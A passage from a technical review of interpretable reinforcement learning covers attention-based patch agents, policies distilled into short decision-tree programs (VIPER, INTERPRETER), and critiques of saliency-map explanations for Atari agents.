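2. Let each one play several episodes and average its scores. Tang and colleagues used 16 episodes for a driving game and 5 for a shooting game.
3. Rank the candidates by their averages.
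4. Move the mean towards the best candidates, and adjust the step size and the covariances.

For example, suppose a policy has one parameter, the current mean is 0, and four candidates with values of −0.12, −0.03, 0.05 and 0.14 score 310, 420, 560 and 600. A simplified version of the method averages the better half, so the new mean is (0.05 + 0.14)/2 = 0.095, and the next candidates are sampled around that value. With thousands of parameters, the covariance matrix also records which changes tended to occur together in good candidates, so later samples contain those combinations more often.

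The agent has to be small because of the size of that matrix. For 3,667 parameters, the matrix has about 13 million entries, which an ordinary computer can handle, but for the world model's 4.7 million parameters it would have about 22 trillion. The method also needs many episodes. According to Pinto and Tavares, the original training ran for 2,000 generations, which for the driving game means 2,000 × 256 × 16, or about 8.2 million episodes.

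### Self-attention as an indirect encoding

Tang and colleagues also argue on theoretical grounds for combining self-attention with evolution. In a *direct encoding*, evolution searches for every weight of a network separately. In an *indirect encoding*, it searches for a small set of numbers or rules that generate the weights. Researchers call the small set the *genotype* and the network it generates the *phenotype*. In HyperNEAT, for example, a small network takes the positions of two units in a larger network and computes the weight between them.

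The argument is that the attention matrix is a phenotype of this kind. Evolution searches for only the 1,184 numbers in the key and query layers, which generate the matrix's 529 × 529 = 279,841 entries. On a 192 by 192 image, the same window would produce 2,209 patches and a matrix of almost 4.9 million entries, still from 1,184 numbers. Unlike HyperNEAT's weights, the entries also change with every frame. *Indirect encodings*, a draft chapter of a textbook that Tang and Ha co-wrote, therefore treats self-attention as a dynamic indirect encoding.

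Let X be the matrix with one row for each patch. The simplest form of attention multiplies X by its transpose, which compares every patch with every other and gives large entries where two patches are similar. This requires no learned parameters, but it can only measure similarity. The key and query layers change what counts as a match, so evolution can make patches vote for corner markers that look nothing like them.

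Tang and colleagues acknowledge that these savings have a drawback, because a small genotype can generate only a small fraction of all possible matrices. Keys and queries have four numbers each, so the matrix of scores before the softmax has a rank of at most 4, however many patches there are. They argue that this restriction acts as an *inductive bias*, a built-in preference for some solutions over others, and encourages the agent to attend to a small part of the image. The encoding probably contributes less to that narrow focus than the cut to ten patches does. If all the parameters in the key and query layers were zero, the votes would be spread evenly, but the agent would still have to keep only ten of the 529 patches.

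### Scores and selected patches

Tang and colleagues trained agents on two games. In CarRacing, a car seen from above drives round a randomly generated track. It loses 0.1 points per step and gains 1000/n points for each tile it visits, where n is the number of tiles in the track, so a car that visits every tile in 860 steps scores 914. In DoomTakeCover, the player moves left and right to dodge fireballs and earns a point for every step it survives, up to 2,100. CarRacing counts as solved when the average score over 100 episodes is above 900, and DoomTakeCover when it is above 750.

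| Agent | CarRacing | DoomTakeCover |
|---|---|---|
| World model | 906 ± 21 | 1092 ± 556 |
| GA | 903 ± 73 | not reported |
| PPO | 865 ± 159 | not reported |
| Deep Innovation Protection | not reported | 824 ± 492 |
| Patch agent | 914 ± 15 | 1125 ± 589 |

(Deep Innovation Protection is a version of the GA that preserves diversity among the candidates. The plain GA fell short on DoomTakeCover without it.)

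Tang and colleagues say that their agent outperformed existing methods, but it's safer to say that it matched a much larger agent. Its lead over the world model in DoomTakeCover is 33 points, and with a standard deviation of 589 over 100 episodes, its average is uncertain by about 59. The CarRacing lead is more certain but only 8 points. The PPO figure comes from the better of two implementations they found online, so it isn't strong evidence about what gradient-based methods could do.

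The result also depended on a large training budget. When Pinto and Tavares retrained the patch agent with half the population, half the generations and half the episodes per candidate, it scored 889 in CarRacing, just below the threshold, and 959 in DoomTakeCover.

The selected patches mostly match what a human player would look at. In CarRacing they lie along the road's edge and move to a bend before the car turns. Most are on the left, which Tang and colleagues attribute to the car always driving anticlockwise. In DoomTakeCover they cover fireballs and monsters, and also the wall when the player nears a corner. Over 20 test episodes, the patches with the highest importance contained corner markers or fire, and those with importance near zero were mostly featureless.

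More surprisingly, some patches in DoomTakeCover stay on the panel at the bottom of the screen, especially on the portrait in the middle. Tang and colleagues suspect that the LSTM uses them as fixed points for judging the distance to the fireballs. That would make sense because the LSTM receives only the patches' positions, but the patches alone can't confirm it.

### Modified tracks and rooms

If the agent uses only a few relevant patches, changing the rest of the image should make little difference. Tang and colleagues tested this without retraining any agent. In CarRacing they shifted the colours of the road and grass by up to 0.2 in either direction, put black bars down both sides of the screen, or added a red blob at a fixed position relative to the car. In DoomTakeCover they raised the walls, changed the floor texture, or added a blue sign with text.

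| Test | World model | GA | PPO | Patch agent |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CarRacing, original | 901 ± 37 | 859 ± 79 | 865 ± 159 | 914 ± 15 |
| Changed colours | 655 ± 353 | 442 ± 362 | 505 ± 464 | 866 ± 112 |
| Black bars | 166 ± 137 | 675 ± 254 | 615 ± 217 | 900 ± 35 |
| Red blob | 446 ± 299 | 833 ± 135 | 855 ± 172 | 898 ± 53 |
| DoomTakeCover, original | 959 ± 564 | not tested | not tested | 1125 ± 589 |
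| Higher walls | 243 ± 104 | not tested | not tested | 934 ± 560 |
| Different floor | 218 ± 69 | not tested | not tested | 1120 ± 613 |
| Sign with text | 240 ± 63 | not tested | not tested | 1035 ± 627 |

The world model and GA scores on the original games differ from those in the previous table because Tang and colleagues reran these baselines with the released code.

The patch agent lost at most about 5% of its score in CarRacing and 17% in DoomTakeCover. The world model lost over three quarters of its score in four of the six tests. Tang and colleagues explain that the world model learned to reconstruct whole frames, so its compressed description includes details that don't matter for the game, and changing those details misleads the controller. They also write that the baselines fail where their agent generalizes, but this overstates the result for the red blob, which lowered the GA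 agent's score by 3% and the PPO agent's by 1%, about the same as the patch agent's.

These tests change parts of the image that the agent is supposed to ignore, and the results support the claim that it does ignore them. However, the tests measure whole-game scores, so they can't show whether individual actions changed. Tang and colleagues acknowledge that the modifications favour attention-based methods. They never changed the objects that matter for the game, and they say their agent might do as badly as others, or worse, if they had. In *Using Selective Attention in Reinforcement Learning Agents*, Tang and Ha (2020) announced CarRacingExtension, a set of modified tracks that other researchers can use for such tests.

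### The fake lane and the cat

Tang and colleagues report two failures in detail. In the first, they drew a second lane parallel to the real one and altered the blue component of its colour. The selected patches moved to the fake lane, and the car crossed over and drove on it. They conclude that the agent generalizes mainly by "attending to the right thing, rather than from logical reasoning".

On the original track, patches along the road's edge fit two descriptions of the policy equally well: the agent follows the track, or it follows whatever resembles the track's edge. Only the second predicts what happened with the fake lane. The display correctly showed where the selected patches were in both cases, but it would be a mistake to infer from them that the agent had learned what a track is for.

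The second failure came when Tang and colleagues replaced the green grass with a YouTube video of cats. The car stopped, and the attention settled on a cat with a white belly instead of the road. The web version adds a video of the arcade game *The King of Fighters*, with a similar result. Tang and colleagues don't say why the belly received votes, but it may have resembled the white parts of the corner markers, which usually rank at the top. When the background was random noise, the module selected only noise, even in agents trained from scratch with that background.

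### Later versions of the design

In *The Sensory Neuron as a Transformer*, Tang and Ha (2021) returned to the background problem and put a new layer in front of the patch-selecting policy. The layer divides the screen into 256 patches that don't overlap and processes each with a copy of the same small network. An attention layer with fixed queries then combines the results into a 32 by 32 grid of codes, and the old policy selects ten of them. The new layer is *permutation-invariant*, meaning that shuffling the patches doesn't change its output, so the agent can drive even when the pieces of the screen are in random order.

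They tested the new agent on four unfamiliar backgrounds. For comparison they used the original agent and a version of it with NetRand, an existing method for improving generalization, as its input layer:

| Background | Original agent | With NetRand | New agent |
|---|---|---|---|
| Training track | 901 | 885 | 801 |
| KOF | −81 | −51 | 646 |
| Mt. Fuji | −57 | 709 | 503 |
| Ukiyoe | −107 | 656 | 661 |
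| DS | −56 | 122 | 171 |

The original agent's scores mean that it covered hardly any of the track. The new agent scored much higher on all four backgrounds, but 100 points lower on the training track. It clearly beat the NetRand version only on KOF, and it did worse than that version on Mt. Fuji.

The new layer also weakens the case for calling the agent self-interpretable. The original agent selected patches of 7 by 7 pixels, but the new one selects codes that each average information from all 256 patches, so the ten selected codes can draw on the entire screen. Tang and Ha instead display the first layer's attention, which is strongest at the road's edges. But this attention is soft, so it doesn't guarantee, as the original's did, that the contents of the other patches never reach the LSTM.

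Some recent work pursues efficiency without focusing on interpretation. Muzaffar, Ahmed and colleagues (2025), in *Optimizing Sensory Neurons*, apply a nonlinear function to the keys in the 2021 agent, aiming to match its performance with fewer learning steps. *DSLE* (2026), a benchmark built on boss fights in the video game Dark Souls, includes an evolved policy with only 1,514 parameters, trained from screen images with CMA-ES. Its input is a compressed description of the whole frame, so it has no selected patches to display.

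Pinto and Tavares stay closest to the original aim. They replace square patches with *proto-objects*, connected regions of similar colour, and describe each by 11 numbers such as its colour, area and centre. A CarRacing frame contains about 13 proto-objects on average, compared with 529 patches. Their agent selects one region and passes only its centre to the LSTM. It has 1,406 parameters, scored 910 in CarRacing and trained in 36.5 hours, while the patch agent they retrained scored 889 and took 97 hours. It usually selects the smaller area of grass, which tends to lie on the side the car has to turn towards.

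In DoomTakeCover, Pinto and Tavares's agent ignores the fireballs. It tracks the monster furthest to the right and moves from side to side in a regular rhythm, which works because the monsters aim at the player's current position. It scored 931, not significantly different from the patch agent's 959. Pinto and Tavares therefore suspect that the patch agent's LSTM may also rely mainly on rhythmic movement and ignore the fireball coordinates it receives. The similar scores are weak evidence for this, since agents with different strategies can survive equally long. A version of their own agent that selects ten regions scored 1,193 and seemed to react more to the fireballs.

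## Policies distilled into short tree programs

Pinto and Tavares could only guess whether the patch agent's LSTM uses the fireballs' coordinates. Kohler and colleagues argue that people can detect and correct a misguided policy only if they can follow its rule from the input to the action. On this view, a policy is interpretable only if a person can read the whole rule. If the policy were a tree program, a reader could check whether any line mentions the fireballs' coordinates, since they cannot affect the action if none does.

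Kohler and colleagues also cite Barceló and colleagues (2020), who showed that computing why a model made a decision takes polynomial time for a decision tree but not for a multilayer neural network. Polynomial time grows manageably with the size of the model.

However, readable programs are hard to train. Moving a threshold slightly usually changes no action, so there is no useful gradient, the same problem Tang and colleagues faced when selecting patches. Researchers have therefore often distilled these programs from trained neural networks.

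### Searching for a program near a network

Verma, Murali and colleagues (2018), in *Programmatically Interpretable Reinforcement Learning*, distilled a policy for driving a simulated racing car with 29 sensors into a short program. A person first writes a *sketch*, a grammar that limits which programs the search may consider. Their sketch allowed if-else rules that switch between PID controllers. A PID controller is a standard engineering formula that corrects a system based on its current error, the sum of its recent errors and the latest change in error.

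The search starts from a program that roughly imitates a trained network. It lists programs with a similar structure, tunes their numerical parameters and keeps the one whose actions are closest to the network's. The new program then drives a lap, and the network supplies the action it would have taken in each situation the program encountered. The search adds these examples to the data for the next round and stops when the return no longer improves.

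One resulting program, for acceleration, uses only two sensors. The target engine speed is 0.44 if the car is within 0.001 of the track's centre line and 0.40 otherwise, on a scale from 0 to 1. The program then computes

acceleration = 3.97 × (target − speed) + 0.01 × (sum of the last five errors) + 48.79 × (previous speed − speed)

where "speed" is the engine speed and an error is the target minus the speed. Anyone with a calculator can work out the action, and the other 27 sensors clearly have no effect on it.

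The programs were slower than the network, taking 61.6 seconds per lap compared with 54.3 on the easier of two tracks, and 45% longer on the harder one. But they finished on all four unfamiliar tracks that Verma and colleagues tried, while the network crashed on every one. The if-else rules contributed little on the easier track, where a program without any was 0.04 seconds slower.

Much of the readability came from the person who wrote the sketch. Without the sketch, twelve hours of searching found no program that could complete a lap. The search also failed when Verma and colleagues left out the examples from the program's own driving.

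### Labelling the student's own states

The second failure is a general problem in imitation. The simplest form of distillation, *behavioural cloning*, records the teacher's games and trains a student to copy its actions. Ross, Gordon and Bagnell (2010), in *A Reduction of Imitation Learning and Structured Prediction to No-Regret Online Learning*, explain why this can fail. Suppose the student makes a mistake with probability ε in the states that the teacher visits, and a game lasts T steps. Any mistake may take the student to a state that the teacher never visited, where it has no examples to copy and may go on making mistakes for the rest of the game. Since there are T steps at which this can happen, and up to T mistakes can follow each time, the expected number of mistakes can reach T²ε. For a 100-step game and an error rate of one in a thousand, that is 10 mistakes, compared with 0.1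 if the student always stayed in states that the teacher visits.

A student that only copies its teacher can fail in situations the teacher never got into, as happened in two video games. In a kart-racing game, a student that copied a human driver did not improve with more data, because the recorded laps were all very similar and never showed how to recover from a mistake. In Super Mario Bros., the teacher always jumped well before an obstacle, so the student, which often ended up pressed against one, had never learned how to get over it from there.

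Their solution is *dataset aggregation*, or DAgger:

1. The teacher plays, and the computer records each state with the teacher's action.
2. A student learns from the record.
3. The student plays, and the teacher gives the action it would have chosen in every state the student reaches.
4. These states join the record, a new student learns from all of it, and steps 3 and 4 repeat.

In step 3, according to *An Introduction to Deep Reinforcement and Imitation Learning* (2025), the teacher considers whether it agrees with the student's action and, if not, what the student should have done. A neural network is well suited to this because it can label thousands of states in seconds. After 15 rounds of DAgger, the kart never fell off the track.

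Training on the states the student itself reaches is especially important when the student is a small tree. A good Pong network rarely lets its paddle drift far from the ball, so its games contain few examples of how to get back. A tree with ten tests will let the paddle drift more often, so it needs those examples.

### Costly and harmless mistakes

DAgger treats every disagreement with the teacher as equally bad. Bastani, Pu and Solar-Lezama (2018), in *Verifiable Reinforcement Learning via Policy Extraction*, point out that a teacher often provides more than its chosen action. A deep Q-network, for example, estimates Q for every action, which shows how much a mistake would cost. Their version, Q-DAgger, gives each state the weight

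weight(s) = V(s) − min Q(s, a), with the minimum taken over all actions a

This is the difference between following the teacher and taking the worst possible action. Consider two states in Pong, with made-up values:

| State | Q(up) | Q(stay) | Q(down) | Teacher's action | Weight |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ball about to pass the paddle | 0.80 | −0.60 | −0.80 | up | 1.60 |
| Ball moving away | 0.50 | 0.52 | 0.48 | stay | 0.04 |

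Suppose the data contain the first state once and the second 20 times, and the tree is so small that it must always return the same action. Without weights, "stay" wins by 20 to 1. The tree then agrees with the teacher in 95% of cases but loses 1.40 in the critical first state. With weights, the 20 copies of the second state count for 20 × 0.04 = 0.80 in total and the first state counts for 1.60, so "up" wins. That tree disagrees with the teacher in 20 of 21 cases but loses only 20 × 0.02 = 0.40, which shows that high fidelity doesn't guarantee a high return.

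Bastani and colleagues construct a more extreme case, in which a policy that differs from the teacher in only one state receives no reward, while a policy that differs in almost every state receives nearly the maximum.

The weights are a rough guide because each state has a single weight that applies to any mistake made there. If "stay" were worth 0.79 in the first state, choosing it would lose only 0.01 in value, but the mistake would still have a weight of 1.60.

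Teachers trained by policy gradients, such as PPO agents, have no Q-function, so Bastani and colleagues use the logarithm of each action's probability instead. If the network chooses "up" with probability 0.98 and the other two actions with probability 0.01 each, the weight is log(0.98/0.01), or about 4.6. A large weight shows that the network is confident, but it may be just as confident when the choice of action matters little.

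### Trees that a computer can verify

Bastani and colleagues combined Q-DAgger with decision trees in a method called VIPER. They wanted policies that a computer could verify, and whether people could read them was secondary. Each tree matched or nearly matched its teacher network:

| Task | Nodes in the tree | Tree's return | Teacher's return |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cart-pole (balancing a pole on a cart) | 3 | 200 | 200 |
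| Simplified Pong without an opponent | 31 | 250 | 250 |
| Atari Pong, from object positions | 769 | 21 | 21 |
| Half-cheetah (a simulated running robot) | 9,757 | 4,014 | 4,189 |

For the simplified Pong, they used an automatic solver to search for any starting position from which the paddle would miss the ball. It found one near the edge of the screen, although the tree had played perfectly in 50 test games. They added one test at the top of the tree, and the solver then proved that the repaired policy never loses. The original network did not fail from that position, so distillation had introduced the fault. But they could not tell whether the network failed from other positions.

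A tree that a computer can verify may still be too large for a person to read. The Atari Pong tree has 384 tests, and the half-cheetah tree has nearly 5,000. Kohler and colleagues call VIPER's trees explainable but not interpretable, because a person cannot simulate them. *Optimal Decision Tree Policies for Markov Decision Processes* (2023) accepts that VIPER's trees are much smaller than DAgger's but argues that they do not yet offer the best trade-off between size and performance.

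### How INTERPRETER builds a tree

Kohler and colleagues limit the tree's size from the start. Their method, INTERPRETER, needs no sketch, but it needs an object-centric state, which is a list of the objects in the game and their properties. For Atari games, they use OCAtari, a tool that reads the objects' positions from the game's memory. The tree can't use anything missing from the list, so a policy for Seaquest can't respond to a falling oxygen level unless the list includes the oxygen bar.

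INTERPRETER first removes, or masks, every feature that never changes. The paddles in Pong move only up and down, so their horizontal positions are useless. The positions of the ladders in Kangaroo are useless too. In Seaquest, masking reduces the number of features from 172 to 54.

It then adds the difference between every pair of remaining features. A test on such a difference is an *oblique test*. If a policy should move up whenever the ball is above the paddle, the boundary between "up" and "down" is a diagonal line in a plot of the two heights. Tests on single features can only draw horizontal and vertical lines, so they approximate the diagonal with a staircase, and each step requires more tests. One test on Player.y − Ball.y draws the line exactly. Subtracting an object's previous position from its current one also gives its speed. The documentation of the code, *Interpreter*, describes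 the differences as a way to help a tree capture more complex patterns in a network's behaviour.

With p features there are p(p − 1)/2 differences, so masking is important. In Seaquest, it reduces the number of differences from 14,706 to 1,431.

The tree itself comes from CART, a standard algorithm from 1984. CART tries every feature and threshold, and chooses the test that best separates the teacher's actions. A common measure of how mixed a group is, and the default in the software that Kohler and colleagues used, is the *Gini impurity*:

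impurity = 1 − Σ p(a)², summed over all actions a

where p(a) is the share of states in the group with action a. A group with five "up" and five "down" states has an impurity of 1 − 0.25 − 0.25 = 0.5. A test that leaves four of one and one of the other on each side reduces this to 1 − 0.64 − 0.04 = 0.32, and a test that separates them completely reduces it to 0. If the states have Q-DAgger weights, each counts in proportion to its weight. The threshold goes halfway between the two nearest values in the data. CART then splits the resulting groups in the same way. It never revises an earlier test, so the finished tree isn't necessarily the best one of its size. For continuous actions, such as the forces in a robot's joints, CART predicts a number instead.

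CART stops growing the tree when it reaches a set maximum number of leaves, the endpoints that return an action. A tree with K leaves has K − 1 tests and 2K − 1 nodes in total, so a "64-node" program has up to 32 leaves and 31 tests. The tree can still be uneven, with many tests for difficult situations and few for easy ones.

Kohler and colleagues repeat this ten times. The teacher plays the first 10,000 steps. In each later round, the latest tree plays another 10,000 and the teacher labels them. The tenth tree learns from 100,000 states, but it isn't always the best, because a capped tree may lose accuracy in important states when it fits the new ones. INTERPRETER therefore tests all ten trees in the game and keeps the one with the highest return. If the teacher has a Q-function and the actions are discrete, INTERPRETER uses Q-DAgger's weights, with the average Q in place of V. Otherwise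 it uses plain DAgger.

Finally, INTERPRETER turns each test into an if-else statement in Python and merges redundant branches. Take this fragment, written here in a shortened form, where NOOP means "do nothing":

```
if Ball.x - Ball.y <= -0.20:    NOOP
elif Player.y - Ball.y <= -0.43: NOOP
else:                            UP
```

Two of the three endpoints return the same action, so one condition is enough:

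```
if Ball.x - Ball.y > -0.20 and Player.y - Ball.y > -0.43: UP
else:                                                     NOOP
```

Kohler and colleagues print UP in both branches of the merged version, which must be a mistake. Merging puts the conditions for an action in one place, but the reader still has to make both comparisons.

### Following one state through the Pong program

One of the published programs plays Pong with an average score of 15.5, where 21 is the maximum. With "gap" standing for Player.y − Ball.y, it is equivalent to the following:

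```
if gap <= -0.59:
    if Ball.x <= -0.61:   return RIGHT
    elif gap <= -0.81:    return LEFT
    else:                 return NOOP
elif Ball.x <= 0.05:
    if Enemy.y > 0.25:    return RIGHT
    else:                 return LEFT
elif Ball.x - Ball.y > -0.20 and gap > -0.43:
    return RIGHT
else:
    return NOOP
```

The coordinates are normalised, not pixel counts. The agent's paddle is on the right of the screen and the opponent's is on the left. The action names come from the Atari joystick, but RIGHT moves the paddle up and LEFT moves it down.

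Suppose the gap is −0.9 and Ball.x is 0. The first test succeeds because −0.9 is below −0.59. The second fails because 0 is above −0.61. The third succeeds because −0.9 is below −0.81, so the program returns LEFT. Screen coordinates usually count from the top, so a negative gap means the paddle is above the ball, and moving it down makes sense.

A reader can also work out what the program would have done with different inputs. With a gap of −0.7, it would have left the paddle where it was. With Ball.x at −0.7, close to the opponent, it would have returned RIGHT and moved the paddle up, away from the ball. The program is easy to simulate, but it doesn't explain why moving away would help. The move may be useful behavior copied from the network or a mistake that rarely matters.

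The fifth comparison is also surprising because, when the ball is on the opponent's side and the gap is above −0.59, the direction depends on the opponent's height rather than the ball's.

### Results against the teacher networks

Kohler and colleagues tested INTERPRETER on eight Atari games, on simple control tasks such as cart-pole, and on simulated robots from the MuJoCo collection. Programs with 64 nodes matched or beat their teacher networks on six of the eight games. On Asterix, Pong and Space Invaders, 16 nodes were enough to beat the teacher. Extracting a program took a few minutes on an ordinary processor, and most of that time was spent playing the games.

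Seven or eight tests can outperform a network. Bastani and colleagues rely on an idea from earlier work on compressing models, that simpler models could represent an equally good solution but networks do better mainly because they are easier to train. If so, a tree can do well once a network has found the solution. Choosing the best of ten trees by return also helps, since a tree that imitates the network poorly but plays well can still be chosen.

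Matching a teacher is impressive only if the teacher performs well. Kohler and colleagues trained PPO networks for 20 million steps as the Atari teachers and report scores relative to these networks. When a teacher had not finished learning, as with some deep Q-networks on the simple control tasks, the trees distilled from it also performed poorly.

The paper calls the scores on the other two Atari games "comparable", but this seems generous for Tennis, because it says elsewhere that no program of up to 64 nodes matches the network on that game.

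Results on the robots were mixed. Programs matched the networks on HalfCheetah and Swimmer but failed to control the two-legged Walker2d and the one-legged Hopper. Kohler and colleagues conclude that some teachers are too complex for oblique trees of this size. Another possible reason is that mistakes matter more on Walker2d and Hopper, where a fall ends the episode. A program with 32 leaves can return at most 32 different combinations of joint forces, which is probably too few to keep a robot balanced. *Iterative Bounding MDPs* (2021) notes more generally that distilled trees perform poorly whenever a tree approximates the teacher badly.

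The success on Atari may not be typical either. *Evaluating Interpretable Reinforcement Learning by Distilling Policies into Programs* (Kohler, Delfosse and colleagues, 2025), a later and broader comparison, found that distilled policies performed worse than their teachers on average, although trees did better than other kinds of program on Atari games.

### Which parts of the method matter

Kohler and colleagues tested what each step contributes by removing the steps one at a time on the Atari games. They found that oblique tests made a large difference, and report that no tree with single-feature tests came close to the teachers, even with many nodes. But VIPER's Atari Pong tree used only single-feature tests and scored a perfect 21 with 769 nodes. The two results are compatible if oblique tests make a good policy much shorter but aren't required for one, which is still a major benefit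 for a method that aims at readability.

Kohler and colleagues add that oblique tests remain easy to understand, since a difference can represent the distance between two objects along one axis, as Player.y − Ball.y does. But CART also selects differences that aren't distances. One test in their Seaquest program subtracts a submarine's previous horizontal position from a shark's vertical position, which has no obvious meaning. The program is therefore simulatable but not fully decomposable.

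Masking also raised scores substantially, partly because Kohler and colleagues recorded runs that exceeded the computer's memory as random play. Without masking, this happened on the games with the most features. For Seaquest, 100,000 states with nearly 15,000 features each come to about 1.5 billion numbers. The gain therefore shows that masking makes the method practical on an ordinary machine, but not necessarily that it produces better trees.

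The most disputed step is the weighting. Bastani and colleagues found that weights made trees about ten times smaller on Atari Pong:

| Score reached | Nodes with VIPER | Nodes with DAgger |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 31 | 127 |
| 20 | 127 | 3,459 |
| 21 | 769 | 7,967 |

Kohler and colleagues found no such advantage in their version of Pong, where trees of equal size performed about equally well with and without weights. They write that this contradicts the earlier claim and suggest three possible reasons: their teachers did not provide well-estimated Q-values, their trees used oblique tests, and they capped the number of leaves instead of the depth.

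Each of these could account for the difference, so the experiment is not a replication. The first seems especially important because Bastani and colleagues distilled a deep Q-network, while the weights in the later Pong experiment came from a PPO network's action probabilities, which mainly reflect its confidence. Kohler and colleagues also say the earlier result came from a home-made version of Pong, but Bastani and colleagues report it for the Atari game and used the simplified version only for verification.

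In their 2025 comparison, Kohler and colleagues found that Q-DAgger worked best on Atari games with object-centric states and plain DAgger worked best on the MuJoCo robots. These results don't favour either method in general. Both did better than behavioural cloning, so the evidence for labelling the states the student visits is much stronger than the evidence for weighting them.

### A program that reproduces an expert's rule

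In a simulation of maize farming, Kohler and colleagues also used INTERPRETER to distil a human expert's rule instead of a teacher network. The rule applies 27, 35 and 54 units of nitrogen fertiliser at 39, 45 and 80 days after sowing. The resulting program had five tests and chose the same action as the rule every time.

The program contains none of the three dates. Its first test checks whether nitrogen minus the number of days since planting is below −17.5. Kohler and colleagues don't define "nitrogen", but the numbers fit if it is the total amount applied so far. After the first dose of 27, the difference drops below −17.5 on day 45, when it is 27 − 45 = −18. After the second dose the total is 62, and the difference drops below −17.5 again on day 80, when it is 62 − 80 = −18. A similar test with a threshold of −39.5 triggers the first dose at about day 40. (The printed program has five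 tests but only four else-branches, so the action for one case is missing. It is presumably to apply nothing.)

Another test checks whether nitrogen minus grain weight is below 13.5. Kohler and colleagues report that the importance of the program's features agrees with agronomic principles, since maize needs the most nitrogen while it grows and while its grain fills, and that an agricultural expert confirmed this. However, 13.5 is exactly halfway between 0 and 27, which is where CART would put a threshold to separate the days before the first dose from the days after it. The plants have no grain that early, so the test probably just checks whether the first dose has been applied. If so, the agronomic explanation of this test is plausible but not faithful, even though the program matches the expert's actions perfectly.

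## The sceptical view of explanations

Readers can check the agronomic account of the maize program against the program's thresholds. A heatmap offers no such check, and it usually fits several accounts of what the agent is doing. Suppose a heatmap of a Pong agent highlights the ball whenever the paddle moves. The agent may be following the ball, or it may be replaying a memorised series of moves and using the ball only to track its place in the series. Watching more games won't show which account is right, because both would produce the same moves in ordinary play. Putting the ball somewhere unexpected might. Sceptics therefore insist that only an intervention can test an explanation based on a heatmap.

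### Blurring one point at a time

Some saliency maps are themselves made by intervening. Greydanus, Koul and colleagues (2017), in *Visualizing and Understanding Atari Agents*, studied agents with a convolutional network and an LSTM but no attention mechanism. To find out how much a point in the frame matters, they blur the area around it, run the network again and measure the change:

I′ = I × (1 − M) + A × M

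saliency = ½ Σ (ℓ(a) − ℓ′(a))², summed over all actions a

I is the current frame and A is a blurred copy of it. The mask M is largest at the chosen point and fades towards 0 around it, so the rest of the frame stays sharp. The logit ℓ(a) is the score of action a before the softmax, and ℓ′(a) is the same score after the blur. They repeat this for every fifth pixel in each direction, which gives 256 points on an 80 by 80 frame. A second map shows the change in the value estimate V(s).

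Suppose the logits for "up", "stay" and "down" are 2.0, 0.5 and −1.0, and blurring the ball changes them to 1.0, 0.5 and 0.0. The ball's saliency is ½ × (1 + 0 + 1) = 1. If blurring the score only raises the first logit to 2.1, its saliency is 0.005, so the ball looks bright and the score dark. Because the changes are squared, the map can't show whether the ball made "up" more or less likely. A blur that raised all three logits by 1 would get a saliency of 1.5, although the softmax would give the same action probabilities. Greydanus and colleagues used logits because the maps were sharper.

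Greydanus and colleagues also tested the method on agents with a known shortcut. They trained agents to imitate an expert and added pixels at the top of each frame that revealed the expert's most likely action. Control agents saw random pixels in the same place. The researchers couldn't tell the two kinds of agent apart by watching them play, but the maps differed clearly in all three games. They then showed 31 students videos of both kinds playing Breakout. The share of students who thought the agent that relied on the hints had the more robust strategy was 48% without maps and 26% with them.

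This is good evidence that blurring can expose a crude shortcut, but the same paper also draws bolder conclusions. In Pong, the map highlighted the agent's own paddle but not the approaching ball. Greydanus and colleagues inferred that the agent had overfitted to its opponent and learned a precise series of actions that exploits a predictable game. However, the blur affects only the current frame, and the LSTM still holds information about the ball from earlier frames, so an agent that tracks the ball carefully could produce the same map. Testing the agent against a different opponent would have helped to decide between these two explanations, but they don't report such a test.

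### Forty-six claims and three tests

In *Exploratory Not Explanatory*, Atrey, Clary and Jensen (2019) examined how researchers use saliency maps. They surveyed 90 papers and found 46 claims about game-playing agents in 11 of them. All 46 treated the bright areas as what the agent focuses on, and 40 also offered an explanation of the agent's behaviour. Only three of the 46 came with further experimental evidence.

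Two of the three cases came from Annasamy and Sycara (2019). They suspected that a Ms Pacman agent had memorised positions, so they put an extra pellet next to a route it knew. The agent kept to its usual route and left the pellet. They also turned a triangular formation of enemies in Space Invaders upside down, and the agent kept shooting from the left and failed to clear it. In the third case, researchers ran more games of Seaquest to confirm that the agent usually died from lack of oxygen.

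Nine of the claims concerned attention maps, and Atrey and colleagues found no experiments supporting any of them. Five of the nine came from Mott and colleagues, including those about path scanning in Ms Pacman and the trip wire in Space Invaders.

Some claims could not be tested. One paper reported that a Seaquest agent had noticed a diver but "misunderstood" it as an enemy, and it's unclear what observation would show that the agent had not misunderstood. Other claims were subjective, because saliency methods provide no way to define or measure a concept such as "aiming". Atrey and colleagues add that people naturally divide a scene into objects with causes and effects, and may assume that the network does too and that the bright patch over the ball corresponds to an idea of a ball.

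The percentages are less representative than they look, since 17 of the 46 claims come from a single paper. But the other ten papers do only slightly better. They contain all three tests and leave 26 of their 29 claims untested.

### Turning a claim into a change in the game

Atrey and colleagues propose a standard form for such claims:

*concepts X* are salient ⇒ the agent has learned *representation R*, resulting in *behaviour B*

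For example, a popular explanation of how agents play Breakout is that they learn to dig a tunnel through the bricks and aim the ball at it. In the standard form, the explanation is that the bricks are salient, so the agent has learned to identify a partly finished tunnel, and it therefore moves the paddle to send the ball there. This version predicts what the agent should do when the tunnel is somewhere else.

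The kind of change matters. Blurring is a *distortion*, which alters pixels but not the game's state, and it can produce frames that the game would never display. A *semantics-preserving* change alters the game but keeps the concept in question, as when the tunnel moves but is still a tunnel. A *fat-hand* change accidentally alters something else that matters, as when moving the player also changes its distance from every enemy. Atrey and colleagues aimed for semantics-preserving changes, using Toybox, a version of Atari games that lets researchers set the game state directly.

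They tested three kinds of saliency map on agents trained to play Breakout and Amidar, a maze game similar to Ms Pacman. The first was the blur-based map. The second, the *Jacobian* map, uses gradients to estimate how sensitive the output is to each pixel. The third, the *object* map, covers a whole object with the background colour and measures the effect.

In Breakout, Atrey and colleagues shifted the wall of bricks sideways. If the map was bright because of the tunnel, the tunnel should have stayed equally bright in its new place. Instead, it became dimmer when the wall moved left and brighter when it moved right. Reflecting the bricks, ball and paddle together didn't preserve the pattern either. They conclude that the brightness depended heavily on location. This refutes the general claim about tunnels, but it doesn't rule out that the agent aims at tunnels in the places where it usually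 digs them, because they measured the brightness of the map and not where the agent sent the ball.

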